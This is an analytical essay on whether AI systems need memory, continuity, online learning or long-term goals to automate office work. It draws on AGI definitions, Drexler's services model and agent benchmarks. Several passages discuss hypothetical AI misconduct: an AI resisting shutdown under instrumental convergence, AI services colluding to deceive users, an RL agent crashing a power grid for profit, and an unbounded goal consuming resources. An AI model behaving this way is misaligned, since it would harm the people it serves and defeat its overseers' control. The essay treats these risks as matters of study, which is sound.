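# Whether advanced AI needs memory, continuity, online learning or long-term goals to do high-value work

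## Which capacities are in dispute, and what would it mean to need them?

Several companies aim to build AI systems that could take over most office work, and researchers disagree about how closely such systems would have to resemble human workers. A human worker thinks in words, remembers what happened yesterday, remains the same person from one year to the next, gets better at the job and cares how things turn out in the long run. One camp holds that valuable work depends on these capacities and that AI will stall without them. The other holds that people assume advanced AI needs these capacities because humans have them, without checking whether the work requires them. The answer affects how soon machines could replace workers. It also affects which dangers to expect, because a system that pursues its own aims for years can do harm that a system without such aims cannot.

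### A bookkeeper and a software agent

A bookkeeper at a small wholesale firm closes the books at the end of each month, which means making the firm's records agree with its bank statements, what customers owe and what the firm owes its suppliers. GMA CPA, an accounting firm, describes this as meticulous work in which small errors can compound over time.

One month a bookkeeper finds that the bank balance is off by £412. She seems to find the cause through an inner monologue, talking herself through the possibilities until one fits. A supplier has billed twice, which she recognises because she remembers him doing the same in March. The owner accepts her explanation partly because she also signed last year's accounts and will be there to answer for them. After a year in the post, she sorts expenses in half the time it first took her. She is also chasing late payers harder than usual because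 the firm will ask its bank for a loan in the spring and she wants the accounts to look sound by then. Her work seems to involve memory, continuity, learning and a long-term goal, but it is hard to tell from watching her which of these the job requires and which she simply brings to it.

Most systems that might take over her work run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text. They usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights are frozen after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not affect its weights.

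To produce an answer, the computer runs the text through the network's layers once. This forward pass yields one token, which is a word or part of a word. The program adds the token to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold about 2 million tokens in its window, or some 25 novels. Many models write a chain of thought, which is text for their own use, before they answer or act. Because every token joins the context, later forward passes can use what earlier ones produced, much as the bookkeeper can go back to sums on a notepad.

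An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. A surrounding program, the scaffold, calls the model, passes its commands to tools such as accounting software, and adds the results to the context. If the owner tells the agent that one supplier tends to bill twice, the agent can act on this for the rest of the session without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. When the context grows too long, the scaffold can replace it with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. The context is lost when the session ends, so the next session starts from the same weights without the information about the supplier, unless the agent saved a note in external memory, meaning a file or database that a later session can open.

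### Five capacities that come apart

An inner monologue is a stream of words in which a mind works something out before acting, and its nearest counterpart in an LLM is the chain of thought. People learn a good deal without one. *Defining Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the examples of muscle memory and of children learning how loud they may be indoors, which they probably don't work out by logic. An LLM, by contrast, can reason for pages about a problem in one session and retain nothing of it in the next.

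Memory across sessions is the ability to store something now and retrieve it after a break. Leonard, in the film *Memento*, cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead. Transformer uses him to illustrate a model with frozen weights and a database of notes. He is also a useful case because he talks to himself constantly, remains the same man and pursues a single aim throughout the film, with no new memories except what he has put on skin and paper.

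People easily confuse memory with continuity of existence, which means that the same individual carries the work from start to finish. Nurses on a hospital ward change with every shift, but treatment continues because the chart stays at the bed. Leonard is the opposite case, since he is there throughout but lacks the memory. An agent that leaves notes for its next session resembles the ward, except that a thousand sessions can run from the same weights at once, which makes it unclear which of them would count as "the" worker.

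From here on, online learning means changing a model's weights during use. Continual learning is broader. *Defining Continual Learning* counts any persistent update during deployment, whether to the weights, the context, a memory bank, the scaffold or the tools. Transformer uses "learning" only for changes to the weights. A saved note about the supplier is therefore learning under the first definition but not the second, although nobody disputes what the software does. Another essay, *Continual Learning*, says that a memory system stores and retrieves experiences, while a learner also changes because of them and generalises. By that definition, a bookkeeper who looks up the note is only remembering, but she has learned something if she begins to suspect double billing from suppliers she has never dealt with.

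The social media feed, which adjusts to each user's interests in real time, may be the closest thing to online learning in wide use. Transformer cites it as a system that "kind of" learns continuously, though it has no inner monologue. LLM developers mostly avoid this kind of learning, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material.

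A long-term goal concerns outcomes beyond the current task or episode, where an episode is the period of activity over which reinforcement learning scores a model. A system can look far ahead without having such a goal. A chess program, for example, may search many moves deep but have no goal beyond the current game. Similarly, a temp who closes the books for one month can reason, remember and improve without caring whether the firm exists next year, and may do that month's work as well as the permanent bookkeeper.

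### Three meanings of "need"

Someone who says bookkeeping needs memory may mean that no system could do it without memory, which we can call "strict need". One counterexample would refute this claim, but failures by today's agents can't prove it, however many there are, because a different design might succeed.

A more modest claim is that present architectures cannot do the work without the capacity. Tests on current agents provide direct evidence about this, though the results may hold only until the next model. Another possible claim is that systems without the capacity can do the work, but systems with it do the work better or more cheaply, so buyers choose them.

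Strict need implies the other two kinds. If nothing can keep books without memory, then present agents cannot do so without it, and any system that has memory wins by default. The other two kinds don't imply strict need, yet much of the argument consists of people giving evidence for a weaker claim and concluding the stronger one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes two objections to using very long contexts in place of long-term memory, neither of which establishes strict need. The first, that it is inefficient and computationally expensive, is about competition. The second, that it fails to scale for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context, is about what present architectures can do.

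The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Transformer, calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the same article, expects LLMs to have a "transformational impact" even if they continue to lack it. Both could be right if systems without continual learning would change the economy a great deal before systems with it outperform them.

### Tasks, jobs and complex decisions

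The answer also depends on the unit of work. A task, such as matching one bank statement to one ledger, has a clear start, a clear end and a result that someone can check. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that the best of 19 AI models reached 77.3% accuracy on 101 accounting workflows of roughly this size. (DualEntry, the firm behind the trial, sells accounting software and has an interest in the result.) The usual measure for agents, the time horizon, is also based on tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

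A job is a set of tasks whose results feed into one another for as long as the job exists. *FINCH* (2025), a benchmark based on real finance and accounting work, describes workflows that mix data entry, calculation, checking and reporting across messy spreadsheets and PDFs. An error in January's ledger carries into February's. A model could therefore complete every task on a list correctly and still fail at the job, because nothing carried corrections from one task to the next. But an employer might be able to divide the job so that each task comes with all the information it needs, in which case the job would require less of the model than it seems to.

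Complex decisions involve incomplete facts and delayed results. A firm deciding whether to extend more credit to its largest customer, who pays late, will not see the result for months, and a bad choice narrows the choices that follow. Two recent benchmarks try to reproduce such conditions. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) contrasts isolated short tasks, at which agents are becoming proficient, with handling long horizons amid uncertainty. *YC-Bench* has an agent run a simulated start-up for a year, over hundreds of turns in which early mistakes compound.

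Both benchmarks combine complexity with length, but a task can have one without the other. A judge may decide a very hard case from the written record, with no memory of the parties and no further dealings with them. A capable stranger might be able to make the credit decision in the same way, if given the customer's whole history. Running the firm for a year and dealing with the consequences of that decision takes longer and might require more.

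### How definitions can settle the matter

Much of this dispute is framed in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the definition of AGI can decide the outcome before anyone looks at evidence. Some definitions list human faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test scores, and weight each at 10%. GPT-4 scores 27% in total and GPT-5 scores 57%, but both score zero on long-term memory storage.

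Hendrycks and colleagues test memory in a new session, with external tools off, after a delay that is often 48 hours' or a week's worth of experience. One sample request would fit the wholesaler's office: format the balance sheet to match the new standard that came up earlier in the week. An agent that saved the standard in a file and opened the file on Friday would satisfy the owner, but on a natural reading of the rules it would score zero, because the file is an external tool. The rules are this strict because Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as "capability contortions" that hide a real weakness. But the zero then measures what the model holds without help, while an employer buys the model together with its files. The memory category also combines two capacities, since it covers storage and is also described as the ability "to continually learn new information".

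The arithmetic leaves room for choice too. With equal weights, a system that was perfect in nine abilities and had no memory would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that such a system would suffer from a form of "amnesia" that the total conceals, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether anyone could call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with a generalised mean. For ten scores *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, each between 0 and 1, the formula is

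*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* reduce the result for an uneven profile. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5's published profile gives 57% at *p* = 1, about 49% at *p* = ½ and 0% at *p* = 0.

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It names no required faculties, so it leaves open whether such a system needs memory. But "highly autonomous" may imply something close to having goals of one's own, and "most work" gives different results depending on whether one counts tasks or jobs. OpenAI has since become vaguer. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

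Some philosophers and scientists think that AGI has already arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. Johnson explains in a University of California account of the comment that they separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have through evolution. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that LLMs form no independent goals by saying that "intelligence does not require autonomy". That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether a bookkeeping job requires autonomy.

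Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several families of definition. The claim held only under the performance-based definition. It failed under the psychometric one, and the economic one could not settle it without evidence that AI had replaced labour. He chose and scored the definitions by himself, so the exercise illustrates how the answer depends on the definition more than it measures that dependence. The same problem arose in public when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.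 Marcus co-wrote the definition on which GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

It is a mistake to argue that automating most jobs takes long-term memory because it takes AGI and AGI includes long-term memory. This argument uses "AGI" in two senses. AGI includes long-term memory by definition on the faculty view, but the claim that automating most jobs takes AGI sounds plausible only if "AGI" means "whatever can do most jobs". Nobody has shown that the two meanings cover the same systems. Hendrycks and colleagues do not make this argument. They state that their score does not directly predict automation, and they use a separate name, "Replacement AI", for a system that would make human labour obsolete. Because the two meanings differ, labelling a current model "AGI" also does not show that it can hold down a job.

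It is clearer to set the label aside and ask which capacities a given piece of work needs. With five capacities and three meanings of "need", there are fifteen separate claims. People have already asserted a few of them, though not necessarily with evidence.

| Capacity | No system could do the work without it | Present architectures cannot do the work without it | Systems that have it win on cost or quality |
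|---|---|---|---|
| Inner monologue | open | open | open |
| Memory across sessions | open | asserted by Hendrycks and colleagues for work that spans days or weeks | asserted by Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Continuity of existence | open | open | open |
| Online learning | open | "probably", for some parts of effective learning, in *Defining Continual Learning* | asserted in *Defining Continual Learning* |
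| Long-term goals | open | open | open |

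## Why do some say these capacities are assumed from human minds?

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the most detailed case for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers tend to picture superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at intellectual work, as an individual that exists continuously, learns from its own experience and pursues aims in the world. Drexler thinks they do so because the only high-level intelligence they know is human. He argues that useful AI could instead consist of many separate services, with no lasting individual behind them.

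### Where the rational agent came from

Drexler was mainly answering *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom concluded that, for a wide range of final goals, an AI would be better able to achieve its goal if it stayed in existence, kept the goal unchanged, became more intelligent, improved its technology and acquired resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, a superintelligent bookkeeper whose goal was to keep a firm's accounts accurate for ever would have a reason to stop the owner from switching it off. Such an AI is defined as having continuity and a long-term goal, and it could hardly pursue that goal for years without some form of memory.

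The usual mathematical model of such an AI is the rational agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions of consistency. (One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.) For such a person there is a function *u* that gives every outcome a number, its utility, and the person always picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

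EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of each outcome if the person takes action *a*.

In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) gives a short history of how people came to model AI on minds. When people first thought about advanced AI, they had no such systems to examine, so they started from the intelligent actors they knew, humans, and abstracted heavily. The abstraction removes human values and limits, but Drexler objects that it keeps the mind's role in guiding decisions and so leaves a "mind-shaped slot" for AI to fill. Bostrom had warned against thinking of AI as human, because human minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler replies that all possible minds are themselves a tiny cluster in the space of intelligent systems.

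He also points out that the theorem requires very little. A system that acts only once cannot have inconsistent preferences, and a system that values all outcomes equally meets the conditions trivially. A translation program's "outcomes" need not include anything after the sentence it is translating, and the formula does not require *u* to depend on what happens next year. This is correct, but it shows only that a rational system can lack long-term goals, not which systems developers will end up with.

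Drexler lists five assumptions researchers often make about advanced AI, which he traces to biology. The last column of the table relates them to the capacities in dispute.

| Common assumption | What engineers can do instead | Capacity in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| It exists as an individual | Combine separate components | Continuity of existence |
| It learns from its own experience | Train on data from many sources | Memory, online learning |
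| It develops by changing itself | Build it, then replace it with a new version | Online learning |
| It exists without interruption | Start a copy when there is work | Continuity of existence |
| It pursues goals in the world | Give it a specific task | Long-term goals |

Inner monologue is missing from his list, so his argument gives no direct help there.

### Learning and doing as separate activities

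People call a child intelligent for learning fast and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. Drexler thinks that definitions of superintelligence conflate these two abilities. They are hard to separate in humans, because people learn by acting and keep learning as they work. AI developers can train a system using a learning algorithm that takes no actions in the world, then stop the training and release a fixed product that doesn't learn from its work.

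To show that the separation makes sense even for people, he imagines a brilliant scientist or engineer whom a drug has left unable to form long-term memories. He says we would still recognise the expert's intelligence, and that seems right. But she acquired her skill over years when her memory worked, and we are picturing her solving a single problem, not doing a job in which each day's work depends on earlier work. The example suggests that solving a problem doesn't strictly require forming new memories, but it leaves open whether she could do such a job.

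His positive argument is that machines can learn better than individuals do. Tesla at the time was making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and could pool their experience. If *N* cars drive at once, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and each car's share of the training cost is 1/*N*. If engineers correct every new error promptly after the first car makes it, any particular car has at most about a 1/*N* chance of being that first car. With 100,000 cars, an event that a single car would meet once in 274 years of daily driving happens somewhere in the fleet about once a day, so a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete.

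These calculations hold only for agents that do similar work, as Drexler specifies. Pooled training is a strong substitute for individual learning when the knowledge is common to many workplaces, but a poor one when it is peculiar to a single workplace. A fleet of bookkeeping agents could learn that suppliers sometimes bill twice. One owner's remark about one supplier would be much less useful to the fleet, and pooled training is a slow and wasteful way to get it back to the only firm that needs it.

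Drexler considers memory optional and thinks designers can make AI systems safer by limiting it. If several systems check one another's answers, they might in principle collude to deceive the user, and collusion is easier among parties that deal with each other repeatedly and can observe what the others did before. He therefore favours fixed copies that begin each problem with no record of earlier ones. He doesn't propose to abolish memory altogether, and he mentions external memories as ordinary parts of AI systems.

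He also considers it plausible that human-like learning from human-like experience may be essential for developing general learning ability, because humans are the only known case of general intelligence and they acquired it through open-ended contact with the world. People who cite him for the sceptical side tend to leave out this concession. He claims that even if developers need such a process to build a system, the system they sell need not go on learning in the same way or have human goals.

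### From bounded tasks to general intelligence

It is not obvious how services that each do only one limited thing could together amount to general intelligence. Drexler's argument that they could has roughly five steps.

1. People value AI for the tasks it does for them, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft. Each such service has a client, and the provider must finish in limited time with limited resources.
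2. No single service takes every competence, so no single system has to have them all.
3. People will keep asking for new services. Making one is itself a series of tasks: finding out what the client wants, proposing a design, building it, testing it, watching it in use and upgrading it. These are bounded too.
4. If AI can eventually automate all human tasks, it can automate these, since AI research and development consists of human tasks.
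5. General intelligence is the ability to acquire and use an indefinitely broad range of capabilities. A set of services that includes the service of making new services has that ability.

Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, and in his 2018 talk he says that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI. Suppose the wholesaler wants a system to predict which customers will pay late. One service asks the owner what she needs, another designs and trains a predictor on the firm's records, and others test it. The predictor then does only that job. None of these services needs to exist between requests or want the firm to prosper. The services that build other services are themselves built by such services, which Drexler describes as a loop rather than an infinite regress.

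Step 4 is conditional on AI being able to learn a job as a person does, which many people doubt. For them, the argument shows only what general AI might look like once it is possible.

Step 5 is nearly true by definition. Drexler counts coordinating other services, acting as an agent and even building dangerous agents as services. He says that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something beyond comprehensive services has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for example as infeasible. With so broad a definition, it is hard to see what could count against the claim that services match general intelligence. The narrower claim that bears on the disputed capacities is that *bounded* services, ones that finish and stop, can cover everything worth paying for. That claim could be false, depending on what valuable work is like.

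### Goals and intelligence

Bostrom is also known for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He and others used it to warn that a very intelligent AI might not have decent aims. Drexler instead uses it to argue that, if any goal is possible, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence and doing nothing else. Instrumental convergence would not apply to such a system, because acquiring resources or preventing its own shutdown wouldn't help with a task that ends in two seconds. Those efforts would waste computing time, and developers who train for efficiency would tend to remove them.

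However, a bounded goal has to be bounded in time and resources as well as in subject. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, telling him around 1990 that a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess might convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a narrow subject, but "best possible" has no limit. Many ordinary instructions, such as "Keep our costs as low as you can", have the same form.

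The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligent systems with small, short-lived goals can exist, but not how often training produces them. Drexler acknowledges that the conditions for avoiding unintended agent-like behaviour among linked services need further study. He describes how a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the flow of money into an account might crash a power grid to profit from a falling share price. He also expects services taken together to drift towards survival and growth, because people keep useful software and scrap the rest. He compares this drift to a tropism, like a plant's growth towards light, and denies that it amounts to a will.

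### Coordination, training and strategy

The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the report in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, found much of this persuasive and summarised it as suggesting that future AI might look like current AI, but better. He still had several doubts. Planning a defence against a nuclear attack, he argued, offers few past examples to train on, and people who do it rely on common sense drawn from thousands of unrelated subjects. Drexler agrees that some work takes broad knowledge and perhaps the ability to learn on the fly, but he still counts it as a service. Alexander wondered whether agents might be easier to produce than services that broad. Training systems in simulated worlds would resemble evolution, and might unintentionally give them drives like those of animals.

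He also asked how far thinking can be separated from agency. People constantly decide where to look, which book to read and whose advice to ask for, and an AI that did the same might outperform one that waited for its input. He asked this in 2019, and such an AI now seems to have the advantage. An LLM agent that chooses which invoices to open is doing what Alexander described. But it makes these choices to complete one task and can stop when the task is done, so such agents are evidence that useful systems act and make choices, but not that those systems have long-term goals.

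Some commenters on Slate Star Codex were more worried about learning. One argued that a service becomes an agent once it trains continuously on data that its own outputs have influenced and its model of the world includes itself. He expected this to happen first with trading systems. Another commenter, who was researching the subject for a doctorate, replied that a system can get feedback from the world without any incentive to change the world for the sake of later feedback. On that view, online learning and long-term goals are separate, even though they often appear together in stories about AI.

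A common objection is that something has to coordinate the services. If one service predicts late payment, another writes reminders and a third forecasts cash, something must detect that the reminders are driving away a customer the forecast depends on. Drexler answers that coordination is also a service, and that a complete set would offer a seamless interface that behaves as people expected a well-behaved AGI agent to. This concedes a good deal, because a coordinator that plans, delegates and acts on results is an agent by most definitions, including the one he offered in the talk. He added there that "agents are great" and that the question is what kind and for what scope. The remaining disagreement is about duration. He thinks the coordinator can work on one bounded assignment after another, while his critics suspect it would need an ongoing concern for the whole operation.

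The objection from training concerns how developers build broad ability. In end-to-end training, they train one network to go from raw input to final result instead of assembling separately trained parts. Drexler expected systems assembled from parts to do better. A driving system trained only on roads would rarely encounter a child running after a ball, he wrote, whereas a component trained on people in playgrounds could predict it. He also doubted that anyone could define a single training objective for everything. In his 2018 talk, he asks what the reward function would be for a system that is supposed to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and robot tennis.

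LLMs have provided an answer for two of those three subjects, because predicting the next token in a very large collection of text is a single objective that rewards knowledge of both chemistry and Greek. Drexler published in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early LLM, and his expectation of many specialised systems has not held up well.

Strategy is the hardest case for a theory of bounded tasks, because the results of a strategic choice may take years to appear. Drexler argues that firms and governments will hand tactical decisions to AI where speed matters, as in missile defence or fast trading, but will keep strategic ones. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also propose excellent options, and a person can choose among them, if necessary in seconds. People can also approve urgent responses in advance, as the United States does in its nuclear planning.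 The AI's task is to draw up the options, so it ends when the list is ready.

This is a sensible way to run things, but it leaves the long-term goal with the human, so it does not show that strategic work can do without one. The owner of the wholesale firm still cares about the spring loan, remembers why she turned down last year's plan and lives with the result. Replacing the owner too would require somebody or something to take over that part, and the services model does not specify what. The arrangement also takes up the owner's time, and she may not be able to judge options cleverer than any she could devise. Alexander thought that if services were less effective than agents, there would eventually be pressure to build agents, a point that the writer Gwern Branwen had developed at length. Drexler disagrees, and Alexander said that he did not understand why.

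### What language models changed

Drexler revisited his report after GPT-4 was released in 2023. He thought that the abstract model had held up well, although the technology had developed very differently from what he had anticipated. He said he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas one LLM can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that an AGI agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, and he now said that LLMs weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He thought general agents might be more directly accessible than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

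LLMs supported his view of learning more than he had expected. They acquire broad knowledge of the world from text, without acting in it, which weakens the case that general ability must come from human-like experience. Their support for his view of goals was mixed. He took LLMs as proof that intelligence can emerge without goals, but noted that a model can readily play the part of an AI that has goals, and become one by doing so.

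The agents that companies have sold since 2025 support his separation of learning from use. Copies start on demand and disappear afterwards, and their weights improve only when the developer releases a new version. AI also contributes to AI development much as he described. Models generate training data or grade other models' answers, and none has to rewrite itself to do this.

His picture of the product fits current AI less well. Developers now use reinforcement learning on long series of actions to train one general model to plan work and use tools. That model does much of the coordinating he assigned to a network of services. A scaffold may split a job among several copies with different instructions, which looks more like his design, but these specialists all run on the same weights. Researchers have also begun to test agents in the strategic role he reserved for people, as YC-Bench does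 with a simulated start-up. Such tests show that developers are not treating strategy as off limits, though not that anyone will give agents a real firm to run.

None of this shows that advanced AI needs human-like capacities. Drexler was wrong that broad ability would come from assembling narrow parts, but a single broad model can still lack long-term goals and memory between sessions.

### Whether the origin of an idea counts against it

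Even if Drexler is right that people believe advanced AI needs continuity and long-term goals because they generalised from their own minds, the belief could still be true. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false because of how people came to hold it. Early aircraft designers, for example, took both wings and flapping from birds. Aeroplanes turned out to need only the wings, and nobody could have worked that out from the ideas' origin.

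The origin does affect how much the belief is worth as evidence. In terms of probability, the odds that work needs a capacity, after we learn that people believe it does, are

prior odds × P(people believe it | work needs it) / P(people believe it | work does not need it)

If people generalise from themselves, and so would be equally likely to believe that AI needs these capacities whether or not it does, then the popularity of the belief is not evidence for or against it. Someone with other reasons to think that bookkeeping takes memory, such as having watched agents fail without it, can keep those reasons.

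Drexler's argument is better than the one from origins, though the two are easy to confuse. He gives reasons why humans would have these features even if intellectual work did not require them. Nobody can copy a brain, so each person must learn arithmetic from scratch. Organisms cannot start up on demand and stop when the work is finished, so they have continuity whatever their job. If biology fully explains a feature, finding it in every competent bookkeeper is little evidence that bookkeeping requires it. The argument works well for continuity but less well for memory, because people who lose the ability to form memories get worse at most jobs, which is evidence about the jobs as well as the people.

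If showing that an idea was taken from the nearest example were enough to refute it, Drexler's own idea of AI services would be refuted too. He based it on the software industry around him, with Google's translation system as a favourite example, and part of his forecast failed because he generalised from the narrow systems of 2018.

Another reason not to dismiss a capacity just because the idea came from humans is that employers designed most jobs for people who remember last week and expect to be there next month. Employers therefore leave much of what workers need to know unwritten. The owner of the wholesale firm has never written down which customers get extra time to pay, because her bookkeeper knows. A job like that may require memory until someone reorganises it, even if the underlying work does not.

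## How much valuable work do systems without them already do?

Most tests of AI models show what a system can do without memory across sessions or online learning, because the model starts every task with the same frozen weights and no record of earlier tasks. If it completes a task, that task does not strictly need either one. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model can fail for many reasons that memory would not fix. Most of the models write a chain of thought, so these tests do not show whether the work needs an inner monologue.

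### Tasks that come with their context

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in which people mostly work on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts from the same occupation compared a model's product with a professional's without being told which was which, although a model's style could give it away.

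The experts compared model and human work on a public subset of 220 tasks, which took professionals nearly seven hours on average. They rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, the best result when the benchmark appeared in autumn 2025. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is a lower bound on what models can do on such tasks.

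Each request contains everything the worker needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, a firm's own software or talking to colleagues. In an experiment, they also cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing guidance on where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

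A bookkeeper who had prepared the same report last month would know most of what the short requests left out. But a capable bookkeeper new to the job might also manage by searching the files more thoroughly or asking a question, which takes initiative more than memory. The experiment does not separate the effect of memory from that of initiative.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model saves an expert who checks its work and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

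*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the expert's review time, *w* is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human's, and *H* is the time the expert would need alone. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so *T* comes to about 360 minutes. The model is 90 times as fast as the expert, but the expert who uses it works only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have finished sooner alone.

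If we set *w* to 100%, the expert still works only about 3.6 times as fast, because almost all the remaining time is review. A model with a perfect memory would run into the same limit unless people came to trust it enough to check less. (The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since it allows no time for checking the human's work, which supervisors often do.)

### Whole projects

Models did far worse on the complete freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on Upwork and included architecture, game development and video production. The freelancers had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 met it on 1.7%.

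Missing memory does not explain this collapse well. Each project came with a brief and input files, and Mazeika and colleagues checked that a newcomer could do the work from these alone. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, an error that remembering earlier projects would not have prevented.

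In 14.8% of deliverables, the files were inconsistent, such as 3D views in which the same house looked different. This looks more like forgetting, but it happened within a single project, and especially when agents used image generators. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially when checking required looking or listening. The models did better at writing reports, retrieving data and coding interactive charts, which are closer to the tasks in GDPval. So the kind of work and the greater length of the projects probably explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks.

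These scores also date from autumn 2025. Newer models were getting closer to acceptable work than older ones, even on projects they all failed, so the kinds of failure are probably a better guide to current systems than the 2.5% figure.

Even a much higher score would not show whether these systems could do whole jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required contact with the client, teamwork or waiting to see how the work turned out. Memory and continuity would probably matter most in those projects.

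### Longer tasks and reliability

The best-known time horizons come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, largely in software, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve for each agent:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

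Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so an agent has a 50% chance of success on tasks of length *h*, its 50% time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025. In May 2026 METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

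Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, which would put o3 at around 20 to 30 minutes. They had too few tasks to measure higher rates, such as 95%, reliably. Even 80% is low for a job whose tasks depend on one another. If a job has ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time, independently, and nobody checks them, the whole job succeeds about 11% of the time.

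The failures occur within single tasks, so they are a reliability problem that memory across sessions would not obviously fix. People do become more reliable by learning from their mistakes at work, but models have become more reliable mostly because developers released better-trained versions.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. A program scores them, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and no other agents are involved. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although performance improved at a similar rate on both kinds.

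Equal multiples on the scale don't always represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less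 well than people did. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer. This limit on training before release would remain even if the models could remember every previous session.

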